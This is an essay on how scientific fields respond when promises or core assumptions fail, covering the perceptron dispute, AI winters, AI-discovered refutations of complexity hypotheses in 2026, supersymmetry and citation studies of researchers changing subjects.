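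In the 1990s, promoters of genetically modified maize made much larger promises. They spoke of feeding ten billion people by 2050, reducing poverty and protecting the environment. Opponents objected to the power of a few large companies and questioned whether Europe, which already had farm surpluses, needed higher yields. The "mad cow" crisis of 1996 had also made people more anxious about new food technology. Joly and Le Renard find that as opposition grew, promoters made bigger claims, which attracted still more scrutiny. The crop had to meet new requirements, such as keeping its pollen away from other maize, and its cultivation in France stalled.

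Joly and Le Renard attribute the difference mainly to a loss of faith in progress that began in the mid-1970s. Before then, promoters could make modest promises because most people assumed new technology was good for society. Afterwards, they had to win over a sceptical public and were tempted to exaggerate. This is plausible, but the two crops also differed in how easily their promises could be checked. French farmers could compare hybrid maize with the old varieties in a neighbour's field, whereas nobody could check in 1998 whether a seed would help to feed the world in 2050. Four French cases (the fourth concerns "smart" electricity grids) are too few to separate these explanations.

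### The perceptron dispute

In AI, the two main rival approaches to building an intelligent machine were symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI programs a computer with explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research presented a neural network called the perceptron to the press in Washington. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, simulated it on an IBM computer, where it learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its visual field.

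The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron one day to walk, talk, reproduce and be aware of its own existence. This prediction had no date, but Rosenblatt said that instant translation of speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains that the simulated perceptron could not have distinguished squares from triangles of similar size placed at random, because it compared images by how much they overlapped rather than by their shape.

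Three American groups led the work: Rosenblatt's at Cornell, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). All three could train networks with one layer of adjustable connections, but such networks cannot compute some very simple functions.

A unit with two inputs, each either on or off, fires if the total weight of the inputs that are on exceeds a threshold. With weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function AND. No choice of weights and threshold makes it fire only when exactly one input is on, a function known as exclusive-or. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold on its own, but then their sum exceeds it too, and the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

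An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, because it can suppress the output when both inputs are on. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they lacked a reliable rule for training the connections when more than one layer could change.

Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s, the group was moving into signal processing. The rule it had invented for training a single layer worked very well for adjusting antennas to ignore interference. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used the rule to clean up signals in modems and cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow later described such a modem as containing a neural network with one neuron.

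Rosen's group at SRI ran out of money in 1966 and moved from perceptrons to symbolic AI. It spent three or four months choosing a new project, a mobile robot later named Shakey, and one and a half to two years persuading ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for it. Some of the people it had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group had worked on them. To learn the main programming language of symbolic AI, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Marvin Minsky, the perceptron's best-known critic. SRI soon became a leading centre of symbolic AI.

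Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971, including Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak. He also worked on experiments on memory in rats and a project to detect planets around other stars. He never got support from ARPA, which could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, while the Office of Naval Research typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000.

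Widrow and Rosen had left the field about three years before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert that many accounts blame for this decline. The book proved that single-layer perceptrons had serious limits and offered a pessimistic opinion, without proof, about networks with more layers. Papert later admitted that some hostility lay behind the research, partly because neural networks were absorbing money and effort. The book's main arguments had circulated by the mid-1960s and may have influenced Widrow and Rosen, and Minsky had advised SRI as a consultant. Still, both men's groups told Olazaran that their own failure to train deeper networks mattered a great deal.

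In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that nothing in *Perceptrons* compelled anyone to reject neural networks as a whole. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block made a similar point in a 1970 review, complaining that Minsky and Papert had treated a temporary starting point as the finished work. In Olazaran's view, symbolic AI won because it had more support, including from ARPA and from increasingly powerful digital computers, and its success then made the rejection of neural networks look inevitable.

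Olazaran's method favours this conclusion because he starts from the theory that evidence alone can never settle a scientific controversy, so something else always must. The technical problem appears more important in his interviews than in his theory. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. For an individual researcher in 1966, leaving seems to have been a reasonable choice.

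Symbolic AI's long dominance afterwards looks more like lock-in. In 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their approach. But competing hypotheses were absent partly because of where the funding had gone. Some researchers worked on back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers, before it became famous, but they met considerable resistance within AI. Interest in neural networks grew quickly when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams developed the method for them in 1986. Earlier funding might have brought this work forward, although slow computers would have limited its usefulness.

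### Funding cuts, expert systems and a change of name

Symbolic AI soon had troubles too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. No such machine existed by 1978, the end of the predicted period.

Governments had begun asking for practical results well before then. A 1966 American report criticised the failures of machine translation, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Pentagon to funding research with a direct military use. In 1973 James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, gave Britain's Science Research Council a sceptical report on AI. He divided the subject into automation, the computer-based study of the nervous system, and the building of robots as a bridge between the two. He thought the first should develop close to engineering and the second close to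 psychology and neurobiology, which left little reason for AI to exist as a separate field. Britain then cut its support for AI, mainly in robotics.

Broken promises may explain only part of these cuts. Growth in American science funding as a whole had slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment applied to every subject the Pentagon supported. Rosenblatt's grants shrank in these years too. Without comparing AI with fields that had promised less, we can't tell how much of the loss came from AI's own record.

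Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the "AI winter" of the 1970s was a decline only in funding. Research continued, often under other names, but its goal narrowed from general intelligence to useful performance on a particular task. ARPA funded a speech-understanding programme from 1971 to 1976. Edward Feigenbaum and others built "expert systems", which used coded knowledge to imitate a specialist in one subject.

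The narrower goal produced the next boom. In 1982 Japan began an eleven-year programme to build a new generation of computers. The United States, Britain and the European Economic Community soon responded with programmes of their own, apparently for fear of being left out. Expert systems attracted businesses as well as governments, but they were expensive to maintain and often failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. By the early 1990s investors had lost confidence, and AI entered what its historians call a second winter.

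Neural-network researchers mostly avoided the label "AI" during these years. In the 1970s, many of those who continued the research worked in neuroscience and psychology, and more of them were in Europe and Japan than before. In 1986 researchers founded a conference on "neural information processing", which later became one of the largest meetings in AI. Galanos notes that by 2019 the press was calling Hinton and two colleagues "godfathers of AI" for work that had not been called AI at the time. Anyone who counted only projects labelled "AI" would therefore have missed part of what became AI's most successful branch.

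The authority to speak for AI also shifted. Galanos finds that outsiders often defined the field for the public, beginning with Lighthill and continuing with popular books by philosophers and psychologists, which promoted the subject while its funding was low. Galanos therefore describes hype as moving from one social group to another instead of simply fading.

Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They disagreed about what AI is and worried that hype would create expectations they could not meet. Many nevertheless admitted to exaggerating slightly to win funding, and some tailored proposals to the government's current priorities. The interviews suggest that a change in the wording of grant proposals is weak evidence of a change in the research, though they cannot establish what researchers were thinking in 1973.

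### How the fields responded

None of these fields simply waited for the promised date and then closed down.

| Case | What happened to the promise | Where people and money went |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen cars | Carmakers missed the 2004 date and hopes fell | Private funding became scarce, funders backed fewer designs, and hopes for battery cars rose |
| French breeder reactor | Officials postponed it and changed its purpose | Ordinary reactors took priority, but Superphénix went ahead |
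| Genetically modified maize | Promoters made larger claims as opposition grew | Cultivation in France stalled |
| Perceptrons | Researchers could not train deeper networks | Widrow moved to signal processing and SRI to symbolic AI, while Rosenblatt stayed |
| Symbolic AI | Researchers narrowed the goal to specific tasks | Money moved to applied projects, then to expert systems |

The speed of the response varied widely. SRI had a new research programme within about two years of losing its grant, while France took 18 years from the first private doubts about Superphénix to officially reclassify it as a research reactor. A reactor involves contracts, construction workers and foreign partners, whereas a research group can change direction by hiring one person who knows the right programming language.

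Skills that were useful in other fields also made it easier to leave neural network research. Widrow could take his training rule into telecommunications and have more success there than before. Rosen's group kept its interest in machine vision when it turned to robots. Rosenblatt, who had championed the perceptron's promise, had the most to lose, but he was also right that deeper networks had great potential.

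Changing the goal was more common than admitting failure. The breeder's supporters first presented it as a solution to fuel shortages and later as a step towards a cheaper reactor, and AI researchers replaced the goal of general intelligence with expert performance. Such changes can be honest adaptations, or they can protect an existing project from a test it would fail. The daily work at SRI plainly changed, while construction at Superphénix continued under a new description.

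### Why these cases cannot show how common lock-in is

Detailed histories are good at establishing the order of events. They show that two leading groups left neural networks before the publication of the book that supposedly ended research in the field, and that officials revised the promises made for the breeder reactor before it was complete. Broad statistics would probably miss both facts.

Reliance on memory weakens the evidence even in this case. In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert put the number of groups experimenting with perceptrons at perhaps a hundred. Some twenty years later, Minsky told Olazaran that there had been "maybe thousands of projects". Other witnesses may have exaggerated or tidied up their reasons for leaving in ways that nobody can now check.

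Survivorship bias affects these cases too. Olazaran picked neural networks partly because the losing side had come back. A method that researchers abandoned in 1966 and never needed again is much less likely to become the subject of a doctoral thesis, so the perceptron may be a misleading guide to how often fields give up too soon. Joly and Le Renard likewise chose their two post-war cases as emblematic of the period. To estimate how common lock-in is, researchers would have to list research programmes before knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them.

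## Historical cases: sciences whose central assumption failed a test

In October 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI found algorithms that disproved four assumptions in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Theorists had been deriving results from these assumptions for up to thirty years. Supporters of hydrogen cars or breeder reactors could always ask for more time, but a mathematical proof leaves much less room for argument. Particle physicists were disappointed more slowly by supersymmetry, a theory that many of them hoped the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would confirm.

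### Four assumptions about hard problems

Finding a fast algorithm for a problem shows that it is easy, but proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Theorists' techniques are nowhere near good enough to do this for ordinary computers, so they assume that a few much-studied problems are hard and work out what follows.

One of these problems, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the time. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. The all-pairs-shortest-paths (APSP) hypothesis was the corresponding claim about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the textbook method takes time proportional to n³ for n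 points.

The other two assumptions concern logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. There are 2^n assignments, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero. Under the strong version, SETH, which concerns formulas with longer conditions, c approaches 1 as the conditions get longer, which would make exhaustive search almost unbeatable.

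| Hypothesis | Time it said was necessary | Time the new algorithms take |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| APSP | about n³ | n^2.9995 |
| ETH | 2^(cn) for some fixed c | about 2^(n × log log n / √log n) |
| SETH | close to 2^n for long enough conditions | the same as for ETH, for any fixed length of condition |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the first two algorithms, which derive from a discovery by Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI announced the algorithm for logical formulas on October 26, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards.

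None of this makes computers noticeably faster. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², and the new method's overheads far outweigh that saving. The new exponent for 3-SAT also shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors left out, it falls to half of n only when a formula has about 10^77 variables. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that even the better version of the algorithm searches exhaustively unless the variables and clauses number at least 2^131071. No computer could store such a formula. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) predict in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that the algorithm will never beat the method that practical solvers already use.

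The damage was to theory, because theorists had used all four hypotheses as premises. Even a tiny improvement of the right kind was enough to disprove them. For 3SUM and APSP, the improvement was lowering the exponent by any fixed amount. For ETH, it was solving 3-SAT in time 2 to a power that grows even slightly more slowly than n. Because SETH implies ETH, disproving ETH also disproved SETH.

### What fell in October 2026

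Theorists connect problems through reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a recipe for turning any case of A into cases of B, so a fast algorithm for B would also solve A quickly. If A is hard, B must be hard too. Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, who run a long-standing blog on complexity theory, give typical results of this kind. One is that if ETH is true, finding k mutually connected points in a network takes roughly as long as trying every set of k points. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) points out that the failure of ETH does not make such a conclusion false but does remove the reason for believing it.

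Because the authors of these results had stated their premises, other researchers could sort the consequences almost at once:

- Problems equivalent to 3SUM or APSP became easier. They include finding the second-shortest route through a network and comparing tree-shaped structures such as folded RNA.
- Problems that theorists had only shown to be at least as hard as 3SUM or APSP lost their evidence of hardness but did not get a faster algorithm. For instance, nobody now knows whether a computer can check n points for three on a straight line in substantially less than n² time.
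- The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, was unaffected. The only obvious way to use the new 3-SAT algorithm on it is to translate it into a formula, and the translation adds too many variables.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) applies the same kind of check to several problems about networks, most of which require a solution whose points are all connected to one another. A natural translation of that requirement into a formula uses about n log n variables instead of n. The new running time then has an exponent of roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is larger than n, so trying all 2^n sets of points would be faster. The old results on these problems therefore stand for now.

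The French breeder programme had nothing comparable. Its supporters kept changing their reasons for it, which made it hard to say what should stop once the pressure on uranium supplies eased. Research agendas with unstated premises, including some in AI safety, have the same weakness.

An assumption can fail even when it is stated explicitly. Theorists had reduced both 3SUM and APSP to a single problem about triangles in networks, so a fast algorithm for the triangle problem would disprove both hypotheses. Most took this as a reason to think the triangle problem was extremely hard, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many regarded it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the subject. Claude found a fast algorithm for a lopsided version of it, which the reductions turned into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP, disproving both hypotheses.

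People outside the field also tend to drop the "if" from conditional results. In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained that journalists were reporting such results as proof that certain algorithms could never improve. Fortnow and Gasarch (2016), in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, replied that some exaggeration was acceptable in exchange for public interest. In 2026 a *WIRED* headline exaggerated in the opposite direction, calling decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

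### The first few weeks

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) object to that headline in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They argue that most of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form if theorists replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent to a fixed lower power of n, such as n^0.99, and the new algorithms reduce it by far less.

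Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem of size s². Under ETH, the exponent in that problem's running time had to grow at least as fast as √n. Under SH, the exponent can't be n to any fixed power below 1/2, such as n^0.49, but it could be slightly smaller than √n. In general, if the reduction produces a problem of size s^b, SH rules out an exponent of n to any fixed power below 1/b. Brunner and colleagues apply this rule to more than a dozen existing results and list the old and new versions side by side.

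SH cannot be used to distinguish running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor. One example is the problem of choosing one cell from each row of a k-by-k grid, in which some cells are linked, so that all the chosen cells are linked to one another. Trying every choice takes about 2^(k log k) steps, and if ETH is true, no algorithm can do substantially better. SH does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps, which for k = 1,000 would reduce the exponent from about 10,000 to 1,000. Stefan Szeider proposed assuming directly that this grid problem is hard, which restores several of the lost results but adds another unproved premise.

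Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses a different assumption. It is, in effect, that the time needed to find k mutually connected points in a network must grow faster with the network's size as k increases. ETH implies this assumption, but nobody has shown that the assumption implies ETH, so it can be true even though ETH is false. Molter shows that earlier work already supports many of the old bounds under this assumption, and proves seven more. Six have the same rate of growth as the old bounds, subject to a technical condition.

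These replacements began to appear within a day. Brunner and colleagues cite a paper that Pasin Manurangsi revised on October 27, the day after OpenAI's announcement, to rest on a weaker hypothesis. On the same day, Michael Lampis answered a question on a website for theorists about how to save arguments that assume ETH. A group at the University of California, San Diego followed on October 28, Xiaoyu Li examined the consequences for learning theory on October 29, and Szeider proposed the grid assumption on October 30. Others posted simpler versions of the disproof. Fortnow and Gasarch report that OpenAI will work with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, to verify and study the disproof.

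The loss of the 3SUM hypothesis disrupted courses that were already under way. Fischer (2026) writes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that many of the results colleagues had planned to teach that term had "disappeared overnight". Fischer offers a repair simple enough to teach.

One of the old proofs concerns a long, rod-shaped robot that has to get from one room to another through small holes in three parallel walls. The positions of the holes represent the numbers in a 3SUM problem. The rod can pass only if a straight line runs through a hole in each wall, so a fast way to plan the rod's route would also solve 3SUM quickly. Fischer adds a fourth wall. Four holes on a line now correspond to four evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 7, 9 and 11, and nobody knows a substantially faster way to find them in a set than to try every possible first pair. The same change restores bounds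 for 19 geometric problems. It does not restore the bound for finding three points on a straight line, because that proof never used the walls.

Gasarch published a textbook on hard problems with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi that year. In Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*, Gasarch describes its material on 3SUM and APSP as "a bit outdated". Demaine also helped to write the defence of SH, so he had an interest in saving the old results. This matters less than it would for a breeder engineer, because any mathematician can check the theorems.

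These papers are good evidence that theorists acknowledged the failure and changed their premises, but weak evidence about where people and money will go. Researchers with work to rescue were the most likely to write in the first month, while anyone who quietly started looking for another subject would have left no paper. Most of the respondents also kept their existing methods, so they were adapting within a paradigm.

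Conditional wording explains only part of this speed. A theorist can change an assumption without building a new laboratory, whereas France had a half-built reactor. AI also helped. Brunner and colleagues used an OpenAI model to draft text and check details of proofs, and Fischer used two models for writing and finding references.

### Whether the hypotheses kept people from looking

About two years before the refutations, Gasarch wrote down why theorists believed the hypotheses. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) published these notes afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* The main evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis was that many people had tried and failed to find a much faster algorithm. Theorists have a further reason to believe that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, since such an algorithm would give fast solutions to every problem in the huge class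 NP. Gasarch knew of no comparable theorem for 3SUM, APSP or ETH and wished there were one.

Fischer describes hypotheses as "signposts that tell us where not to look". While people trust such a hypothesis, fewer of them look for the solutions it rules out, so the continued lack of a solution is weaker evidence that none exists. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which can make the reputation self-fulfilling. This resembles lock-in, but people are held back more by a shared belief about the problem than by their own past investment.

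The history of the 3SUM algorithm gives this suspicion some support. The algorithm adapts techniques for multiplying matrices that Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith published in 1981 and 1982, so its ingredients had been available for more than forty years. It skips steps that contribute only to unneeded entries of the answer, whereas ordinary methods compute every entry. Combined with Schönhage's technique, this saves enough steps to beat n².

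Once people knew a faster algorithm was possible, they soon found others. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, published a different algorithm in mid-November and disproved the corresponding hypothesis for sums of every odd count of numbers from five up. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to extend their result beyond three numbers and could not.

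But researchers had kept working on these problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a long series of papers that reduced the running time for APSP by smaller factors. They had also tried to skip unnecessary steps in other matrix methods, without success, before Claude found one that worked. So the belief that the problems were hard may have reduced the number of attempts, but even two leading experts who tried a similar approach did not find the answer.

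There were no reliable warnings either. Theorists knew that 3SUM and APSP were much easier on some idealised, more powerful computers, which in hindsight looks like a hint. They knew of nothing similar for logical formulas, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggested that disproving SETH might need other techniques. OpenAI disproved SETH a few weeks later. In 2016, Fortnow had written that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions but that a disproof was unlikely in the near future, a forecast that held for ten years.

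Alman and Vassilevska Williams make the best case for having persisted with reductions. They write that "the hypotheses were made to be tested" and count the refutation as a great success for the field. The reductions remain correct whether or not the problems are hard, and thanks to thirty years of them, one new algorithm sped up dozens of problems at once. On this view, a career spent on reductions was worthwhile regardless of how the test came out.

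A reduction that ran only from 3SUM to another problem now gives neither a faster algorithm nor evidence of hardness. Fischer defends the old hypotheses on more modest grounds, arguing that even a false hypothesis can be useful as long as it marks the limits of current techniques and saves people from repeatedly attacking the same obstacle in different forms.

There is less agreement about what to do next. Gasarch suggests assuming that 3SUM takes at least n^1.5 time, "at least until AI gives" an algorithm with an exponent of 1.499999. Brunner and colleagues likewise list weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails. Researchers could keep falling back on weaker hypotheses indefinitely, and the result of Chan and colleagues shows that the closest fallback may not last six weeks. On the other hand, SH was nine years older than ETH, so nobody invented it to rescue a failed idea, and Brunner and colleagues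 state exactly what researchers lose by making the change.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) treats the refutations as a reason to rely less on hypotheses in general. Theorists can already prove, without any assumption, that some problems are hard for restricted kinds of computation. Refuting another hypothesis wouldn't affect these results, but they don't rule out faster algorithms on an ordinary computer.

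### Supersymmetry after the collider

Supersymmetry is the theory that every known type of particle has an undiscovered partner. It appealed to physicists partly because partners of moderate mass would explain why the Higgs boson, the particle associated with how other particles get their mass, is so light. Without them, or something else new, existing theory seems to account for the Higgs boson's low mass only if very large numbers cancel almost perfectly. Many physicists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to produce some of the partners. Experiments there found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no supersymmetric particles.

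*Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) reports a survey that asked physicists to assume the LHC would find new physics and to say which model was most likely to explain it. Supersymmetry was the most common first choice, but only 23% to 24% picked it. Roughly half as many chose models that only added more Higgs particles. Because the question assumed a discovery, the survey did not measure how many physicists expected one. The answers suggest that the whole field never shared supersymmetry as a premise, whereas ETH was nearly a shared premise in its part of complexity theory.

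The survey also asked which model physicists preferred regardless of what the LHC might find. Answers changed noticeably for one rival model, in which a new strong force plays the role of the Higgs boson. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* concludes that preferences depend partly on things other than facts and evidence. That may be true, but a physicist can also reasonably find a model promising while expecting that the LHC won't be able to confirm it.

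Physicists could have stated their expectations as conditionals, as complexity theorists do, for example that if supersymmetry explains the light Higgs boson without any delicate cancellation, then some partners should be light enough for the LHC to produce. But cancellation comes in degrees, and a theorist who accepts a cancellation to one part in a thousand can accept much heavier partners than one who accepts only one part in ten. A search that finds no partners below some mass therefore only makes the remaining versions of supersymmetry less attractive, whereas an algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992 would disprove the 3SUM hypothesis as completely as one with an exponent of 1.5. The search also relies on assumptions about how the partners would decay, so it could miss a partner that decays differently.

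Stating a tolerance in advance would still have helped. Theorists could have said which predictions depended on a limit of one part in ten, and readers could have crossed those out as the searches went on. Theorists would still have had to decide for themselves when to change subject, just as they had to decide after the refutation of ETH whether to adopt SH, choose another assumption or work on something else.

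Physicists who stayed with supersymmetry have a good defence. The LHC has not confirmed any rival theory either, so the null results were a reason to doubt all of them, but not obviously a reason to switch. Supersymmetry also has attractions that never depended on the LHC. In some versions, the lightest partner particle could account for dark matter, the unseen mass whose gravity holds galaxies together, and the strengths of three of the fundamental forces converge at very high energies. These reasons might persuade a newcomer to start work on the theory today, in which case the veterans are not locked in. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to compare what new doctoral students and established theorists chose to work on before and after the searches found no evidence for the theory. A survey of expectations can't settle the question.

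## Publication statistics: what it costs scientists to change direction

Publication records show what millions of scientists worked on, without relying on their answers to surveys. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues used 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 to study what happens when researchers move away from their earlier subjects, which they call pivoting. The further researchers moved, the less often other scientists cited the resulting papers.

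### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues infer a paper's subject from the journals it cites. They count how often it cites each journal, do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years, and compare the two lists. The size of the pivot is one minus the lists' cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely their proportions match. The pivot size is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the lists have no journal in common.

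Suppose an author's recent papers cite a physics journal three times and a chemistry journal four times. The next paper cites the chemistry journal three times and a biology journal four times. Multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the results gives 3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4 = 12. The length of each list of counts is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for both. The cosine similarity is 12 / (5×5) = 0.48, and the pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If the new paper had cited only the biology journal, the pivot would have been 1.

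A pivot of 0.52 is ordinary. In 2020 the median for papers unrelated to COVID-19 was 0.60, so most scientists draw on a fairly different mix of journals from one paper to the next. The average pivot is about 0.7 when researchers publish in a broad field that is new to them, as when a physicist publishes a first paper in biology, and about 0.5 otherwise.

### The penalty

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the most-cited 5% in its field and year, so an average paper has a 5% chance of being one. When they sorted papers into twenty equal groups by pivot size, the chance was 7.4% in the group with the smallest pivots and 2.2% in the group with the largest. This penalty appears in about 93% of fields and has grown over five decades, plausibly because each field now has more for a newcomer to learn.

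Small pivots were three to seven times as common as large ones among the most-cited papers, whether Hill and colleagues looked at the top 10% or the top 0.1%. The citation data therefore do not show a pattern in which large pivots usually fail but occasionally produce a breakthrough, which could have made them worthwhile.

Weaker researchers may pivot more, so Hill and colleagues' working paper, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), compares each researcher's papers with one another. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than that person's other work, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. This within-researcher gap is 3.9 points instead of 5.2, so differences between people explain some of the penalty but not most of it.

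Another possible explanation is that the new work is just as good but its readers don't know the author. To test this, Hill and colleagues looked at authors who had published several papers in the same journal, where the readership is roughly constant. The penalty was 26% smaller than in the ordinary within-author comparison, so reputation seems to explain some of the penalty but not most of it.

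That remainder could reflect missing expertise. Papers with large pivots tend to cite journals that scientists rarely cite together, so the work is new to science as well as to the scientists doing it. But these papers contain fewer of the familiar combinations of journals that successful papers usually build on.

Young scientists face the penalty too. Hill and colleagues compared authors who had each published five papers in the previous three years. The estimated penalty was, if anything, larger for those in their first three years of publishing than for those with ten or more years' experience, though the difference could be chance. This is evidence against the idea that a field can change direction with little penalty by leaving the change to its junior members.

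### When earlier findings prove unreliable

Scientists usually choose when to pivot, and they may pivot because their old subject is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed scientists to change subjects. They started with 13,455 papers that journals later retracted, usually because of error or misconduct, and followed other researchers who had cited those papers before the retraction. They excluded researchers who had written the retracted papers, because their careers might suffer for other reasons.

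For comparison, they used 162,793 researchers who had published at similar rates and had cited different papers from the same journals and years. They measured how each group's work changed after the retraction. If both groups' work would have changed similarly without the retraction, the difference between those changes is the effect of the retraction.

Hill and colleagues also ran a smaller test in psychology, where a large project had reported in 2015 that it could not repeat the findings of 64 out of 100 papers from 2008. They followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed findings.

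| Researchers who had cited | Number | Increase in average pivot | Fall in chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | 0.025 | 0.4 points |
| a retracted paper at least twice | 18,505 | 0.037 | 0.7 points |
| a failed psychology finding repeatedly | 843 | 0.014 | 1.5 points |

Researchers moved when a paper they relied on was retracted, and those who had relied on it more heavily moved further. But the moves were small. Even an increase of 0.037 is less than a fifth of the difference associated with publishing in a new broad field. An average this low could mean that nearly everyone adjusted slightly, or that a few people left while most carried on. Many who stayed probably had no reason to leave, since a researcher can cite a paper twice without depending on it.

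The fall in hits is harder to interpret. Hill and colleagues also estimate the penalty by assuming that the retraction reduced citations only by making people pivot. Going from no pivot to a full one then lowers the chance of a hit by 19 percentage points among those who had cited a retracted paper more than once, compared with about 4 points in the ordinary within-author estimate. In psychology the same calculation gives a drop of 112 points, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

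So the failed findings must have done damage in other ways too. Researchers may have lost months on projects they had to abandon, or readers may have become suspicious of the whole subject. Forced moves may also reduce impact more than voluntary ones, because people who choose when to move can wait for a good opportunity. The test is good evidence that a failed premise makes people move and that their work then has less impact, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from moving.

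A retraction is also a much smaller event than the failure of a field's central assumption. It removes one paper, usually with a clear public notice, and most of the surrounding literature survives. A small pivot also doesn't always mean that people ignored the failure. The complexity theorists who replaced the Exponential Time Hypothesis probably still cite most of the same journals, so many of them would hardly have moved by this measure.

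### The pull of COVID-19

The pandemic gave scientists a reason to move towards a subject instead of away from one. The median pivot in 2020 was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers, compared with 0.60 for other papers. One researcher who had modelled crime patterns had a pivot of 0.95 when he or she wrote about forecasting the epidemic. Another, who had already studied a related coronavirus in camels, had a pivot of 0.18.

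These papers were too recent for a fair count of citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by its journal's past record of publishing hits. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that COVID-19 papers did better than average on this measure, but did worse the further their authors had moved. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared papers by the same person. Larger pivots went with weaker journals in only about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers from that year.

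In more than 80% of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 were older on average than their colleagues and had stronger citation records. They also worked in larger teams, with about 1.5 more co-authors than was normal in their field, and often with people they had not worked with before. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with better results but did not remove the penalty for changing direction.

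COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a grant, and in science generally, the larger the pivot, the less likely a paper is to acknowledge one. Grants often pay for a particular agenda, so a scientist who changes subject may have to begin the new work without a grant. Funders could reduce this cost directly.

Hill and colleagues could not study the pandemic the way they studied retractions, because it affected all of science at once and left no group for comparison. Scientists also knew immediately that the new subject was important, whereas someone leaving a failed research programme may have no such obvious subject to move to.

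### What it takes to redirect a scientist

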